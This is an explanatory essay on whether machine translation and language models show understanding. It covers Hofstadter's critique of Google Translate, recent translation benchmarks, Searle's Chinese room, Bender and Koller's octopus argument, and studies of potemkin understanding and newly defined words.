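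### Hofstadter's trials of Google Translate

In January 2018, less than two months before Microsoft claimed parity in translation, Hofstadter published "The Shallowness of Google Translate" in *The Atlantic*. *Douglas Hofstadter on the limitations of machine translation* (2018) quotes his opening example, about a couple who own two of everything: "There's his car and her car, his towels and her towels". In French, the word for "his" or "her" agrees with the thing owned, so both cars are *sa voiture*. Google Translate wrote the equivalent of "his car and his car", which loses the distinction between the two owners. A person who pictures the couple will see the problem and add *à lui* ("of his") and *à elle* ("of hers").

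Hofstadter also tried Google Translate on a passage from a memoir by the Chinese writer Yang Jiang. *South Study Walking* (2018), which reprints that part of his essay, is named after Google's word-for-word translation of an old court title for scholars who attended the emperor. Each Chinese word has a plausible English equivalent, but the resulting phrase means nothing to a reader who doesn't know the court title.

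Hofstadter thought Google Translate made these mistakes because it dealt only with words. When he translates, he first takes in the ideas, "letting them slosh back and forth in my mind" (quoted in Paper Republic's *Douglas Hofstadter on Machine Translation*), and only then looks for words in the other language.

Hofstadter's critics mostly accepted that Google Translate made the mistakes he described. *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI* (2018) agrees that the program did not usually match even good human translators, though it says he was badly wrong on other points. Language Log's *Don't blame Google Translate* objects that he faulted the program for not translating as well as he does. Hofstadter is an accomplished literary translator, so his standard was much higher than an ordinary translation agency's.

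Testing current systems on his own sentences would unfairly favor them, since they have probably trained on the essay. Two newer sentences in the benchmark by Zouhar and colleagues are a better test. One is about two nurses who share a men's world record. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both turned the nurses into women in Czech. This is the same sort of mistake as "his car and his car", because the translator has to picture the people to notice it.

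The other sentence comes from WMT's 2026 test and begins "He was enthusiastic today and travelling beautifully". "He" is evidently a racehorse, although the passage doesn't mention one, and the human translator wrote that he galloped. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that he ran, while Google Translate used the Czech word for going on a journey. Human raters gave GPT-5.6 Sol 100, Gemini and the human translator 90, and Google Translate 70, but an automatic metric ranked Google Translate first. So the language models could infer an unstated fact about the scene in this sentence but missed a fairly obvious one in the first, though two sentences can't show how often either happens.

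### Ability that comes from general training

In translation, general language ability has led to success on a narrow task. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the AI system that did best at WMT 2025, is a general-purpose language model, and it outperformed systems built for translation. Researchers had long hoped for the reverse, that success on narrow tasks would lead to general language ability.

This supports the idea that good translation draws on broad knowledge. A model trained on racing reports, legal contracts and cookery books is more likely to interpret "travelling" correctly when it describes a horse.

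But general-purpose models have other advantages. They are much larger than most translation systems, and their training data includes many translations from the web. They have also trained on far more text in the language they translate into, which helps them write it fluently whether or not they have more knowledge of the world. The WMT results suggest that the amount of such text matters a great deal, since Claude 4 did far worse in Icelandic than in German although its knowledge of the world was the same in both cases.

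General training on a smaller scale also wasn't enough. Emelin and Sennrich tested three networks for each language. One had first been trained on ordinary text in many languages, which they thought might give it some common sense, but it did no better than the other two.

A controlled experiment would train two models of the same size on the same translations and the same amount of text in each language. One model's text would cover every subject, and the other's would leave out animals and sport, for example. If only the first model could translate the sentence about the racehorse, the difference would have to come from knowledge of the subject.

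Even then, a high translation score would be uncertain evidence of general ability. A developer could train a small system on millions of translations by a large general-purpose model. The small system might score nearly as well on ordinary text without being able to answer a question or follow an instruction. Today's best translation systems are generally capable because of how developers made them, and a different method could produce the same score without that general ability.

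### The Chinese room

Some philosophers think that no score could show understanding, however high it was and however varied the test. The best-known argument for this is John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980. Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a large rulebook in English. People pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and passes out other characters, which are excellent answers. The argument can be set out as follows:

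1. The man's answers are as good as those of a native speaker.
2. He understands no Chinese.
3. A computer running a program does only what he does, which is to manipulate symbols according to rules about their shape.
4. Therefore running a program that gives good answers is not enough for understanding.

The usual objection is that the man is only one part of the system. Nobody expects a single brain cell to understand Chinese, and perhaps the man, the rulebook and his notes together understand it even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the whole rulebook and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system and still wouldn't know what any of the characters meant. Defenders of the objection reply that a person following billions of memorised rules might unknowingly be carrying out a process that understands Chinese.

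The disagreement depends on whether we trust our intuition about the second premise. We can easily imagine a man with a phrasebook, who obviously understands nothing. But carrying out a large neural network's computations by hand would take far longer than a lifetime for a single answer. That is much harder to imagine, so our intuitions about it may be unreliable.

If Searle is right, better translations can't show that a machine understands language, because his argument already assumes the machine's answers are perfect. He argued that adding cameras and microphones wouldn't make it understand either, because their signals would reach the man in the room as more symbols.

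### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, make a narrower argument, which applies only to systems trained on nothing but text. They call the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or sounds, its form. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, the things speakers want to get across. The relation M contains every pair (e, i) in which someone can use expression e to convey intent i. To understand an expression is to work out i from e. The argument is then short:

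1. Meaning links expressions to intents, which concern things outside language.
2. A language model's training data contains only expressions.
3. Expressions alone don't carry enough information to recover the link.
4. Therefore a language model cannot learn meaning.

A story supports the third premise. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on the islands, but it is good at finding patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A itself.

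The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that about similar messages, and A is satisfied. But when a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to say. Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, a language model from 2019, a similar question, and it replied "You're not going to get away with this!"

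The bear example makes part of the argument testable, because it implies that a system trained only on form will eventually fail when somebody needs help with a new problem. GPT-2 did fail, but a current chatbot would give sensible advice about bears and sticks. Bender and Koller could answer that developers no longer train models on text alone, or that the web is full of advice about bears. But they also argue that the amount of text makes no difference, because people keep having new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies.

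Bar-Hillel had already described a way round that problem. People know infinitely many facts about the number of chairs in a room without memorising them, because they can infer each one when needed. A model that has learned general patterns can likewise reply to messages that weren't in its training data. Whether it does so reliably has to be tested by experiment, because the infinite number of possible messages doesn't settle the question.

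Bender and Koller acknowledge that the argument also has an awkward consequence for translation. In 2018 researchers built systems that learned to translate between two languages from separate collections of text in each, without any translated sentences. This is possible because words form similar patterns in different languages. The French word for Monday, for example, relates to the words for the other days of the week much as the English one does, so a program can line up the two patterns. If such systems became as accurate as those trained on translated sentences, Bender and Koller write, it might follow that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

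Anyone who accepts the octopus argument should therefore hesitate to treat translation as a test of understanding. Today's best machine translation systems learned mostly from ordinary text, so if accurate translation does require understanding, there is reason to doubt the third premise.

### Replies to the octopus argument

One reply is to reject the first premise. In 2022 the cognitive scientists Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued that much of a word's meaning comes from its role in a network of concepts. Knowing what "uncle" means is largely knowing how uncles relate to parents, brothers and nephews, which nobody could learn just by looking at uncles. Words such as "justice" and "unicorn" also have meanings, although nobody can point to the things they name. A language model can learn such relations from text.

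The relations between words may still not determine what the words refer to. *Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) argues that this ambiguity prevents language models from tying words to definite concepts. For example, if someone swapped "left" and "right" in every book ever written, the books would remain consistent with one another, and a reader who had never seen anything could not tell which version was true. But to translate "left" as *gauche*, a translator only needs to know that the two words have the same place in their languages. Translation may therefore require knowing how concepts relate to one another, but not how they connect to the world.

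Another reply is that text contains enough information to learn meaning, even as Bender and Koller define it. People write about the world, and their writing reflects its structure. Someone who has never been to Antarctica can learn a lot about it from books. Bender and Koller would say that this person already knows what ice and cold are. They cite the philosopher Stevan Harnad's point that nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone, because every definition leads only to more Chinese words. A language model has much more than a dictionary to learn from, since most texts describe events instead of defining words, but it starts without any experience of ice.

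Researchers have also looked inside models for signs of what they have learned. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They gave it neither the board nor the rules, but they could still tell from its internal activity which squares held which colour of piece. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in the altered position. It had evidently built a model of the board from the moves alone and was using it to make its predictions.

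This is good evidence against the strongest version of the third premise, that a system can learn nothing about the world from form. But Othello is a tiny world with exact rules, and its moves describe the board much more completely than sentences describe the world. Bender and Koller also accept that networks capture some aspects of meaning, such as which words are similar, but they deny that this amounts to understanding what a speaker intends.

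Training on images and sound weakens the second premise. Bender and Koller agree that a system could learn meaning from text combined with pictures or other information about the world, to the extent that this information reflects what speakers intend. They also allow that a system may learn some meaning from computer code alone, because programmers often include tests that state what a program should produce. Most leading models now train on text, images and code, so the octopus argument does not apply to them in its original form, although Searle's argument still does.

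### Defining a concept and using it

Someone who accepts Searle's argument and someone who rejects it can agree about the result of every possible test and still disagree about whether a machine understands, so no experiment will resolve their disagreement. But if understanding language means grasping what is meant well enough to use it correctly in new situations, researchers can test for it, and the dispute is then about how far a model's ability extends beyond the questions it has already answered.

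Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested this by asking models to define a concept and then use it. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways, and a good exam rules them all out. For example, someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions reveal the mistake. The same exam is valid for a model only if any misunderstanding the model could have is one that people have too. They use the term "potemkin", after the fake villages of Russian legend, for cases where a model passes the exam without understanding the concept.

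In one study, seven models correctly defined concepts from literature, game theory and psychology 94.2 percent of the time, across 32 concepts. After defining a concept correctly, they still got 40 percent of the answers wrong when asked to write an example of it, and the same share wrong when asked to edit one. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then failed to write a verse that followed it.

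The models also had to say whether a given example fitted the concept. They were wrong about 28 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The published failure rate is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1.

The study's main weakness is that it has no human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues say, with examples, that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, but they did not give people the same tasks. Many students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium but fail to find one. The researchers recognised this and checked whether models that had answered some practical questions correctly, as well as defining the concept, did much better on further questions, but these models did only modestly better. Some answers were also matters of judgement, such as whether a Reddit post showed a particular psychological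 bias.

Two automatic tests gave less consistent results. In one, a model wrote an example of a concept and later judged whether that example was correct. In the other, it wrote and answered new questions related to ones it had got right, and then graded the answers. Claude 3.5, for example, correctly worked out that the great-grandchildren of two brothers are third cousins, but then marked that answer as incorrect. Both scores below run from 0 (perfect) to 1 (no better than guessing).

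| Model | Judging its own examples | Grading its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.09 | 0.86 |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were by far the worst at judging their own examples but among the best at grading their own answers. If both tests measured the same failure to grasp concepts, we would expect them to rank the models more similarly. The grading test also required models to deliberately write slightly wrong answers and then reject them, so a model could lose points because its "wrong" answer was acceptable.

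All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do much better, though the sentence about the nurses suggests that the problem had not disappeared by 2026. Zouhar and colleagues point out that a language model can easily spot the mistake if told to check the nurses' sex. A model can apparently have the relevant knowledge and still not use it while translating.

### New meanings for familiar words

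Wu, Court and Elsner ran a more systematic test in *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (November 2026), giving familiar Chinese nouns new meanings that no model could have memorised. They told models, for example, that the word for "programmer" means "apple", then asked for English translations of sentences about ripeness or employment. They tested nine models, the newest of which was GPT-5.5, on 150 nouns.

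The models used the new meaning in 86 percent of translations when it suited the sentence, and in 64 percent when the usual meaning suited it better. When the instructions said only that the word "may mean" apple, the figures were 75 and 39 percent. The models therefore chose the meaning partly from context, as Bar-Hillel's reader does with "pen", and relied on context more when the definition was uncertain. They can't have learned the answers from similar sentences with the same word, because people don't use "programmer" to mean apple.

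The models varied widely around this average, however. Gemma-3-27B, a model from Google, used the new meaning 98 percent of the time, so it must have used it in nearly every sentence plainly about a programmer. It may have been following the instructions, which defined the word, rather than failing to understand.

When Wu and colleagues told the models to ignore any new definitions, the models still used the new meaning 60 percent of the time, which obedience can't explain. People might also be confused by an instruction to ignore new definitions followed immediately by a new definition, but the study didn't test people. GPT-5.5 followed the instruction better when it was allowed to reason before answering, while two Qwen models that reasoned still used the new meaning almost every time.
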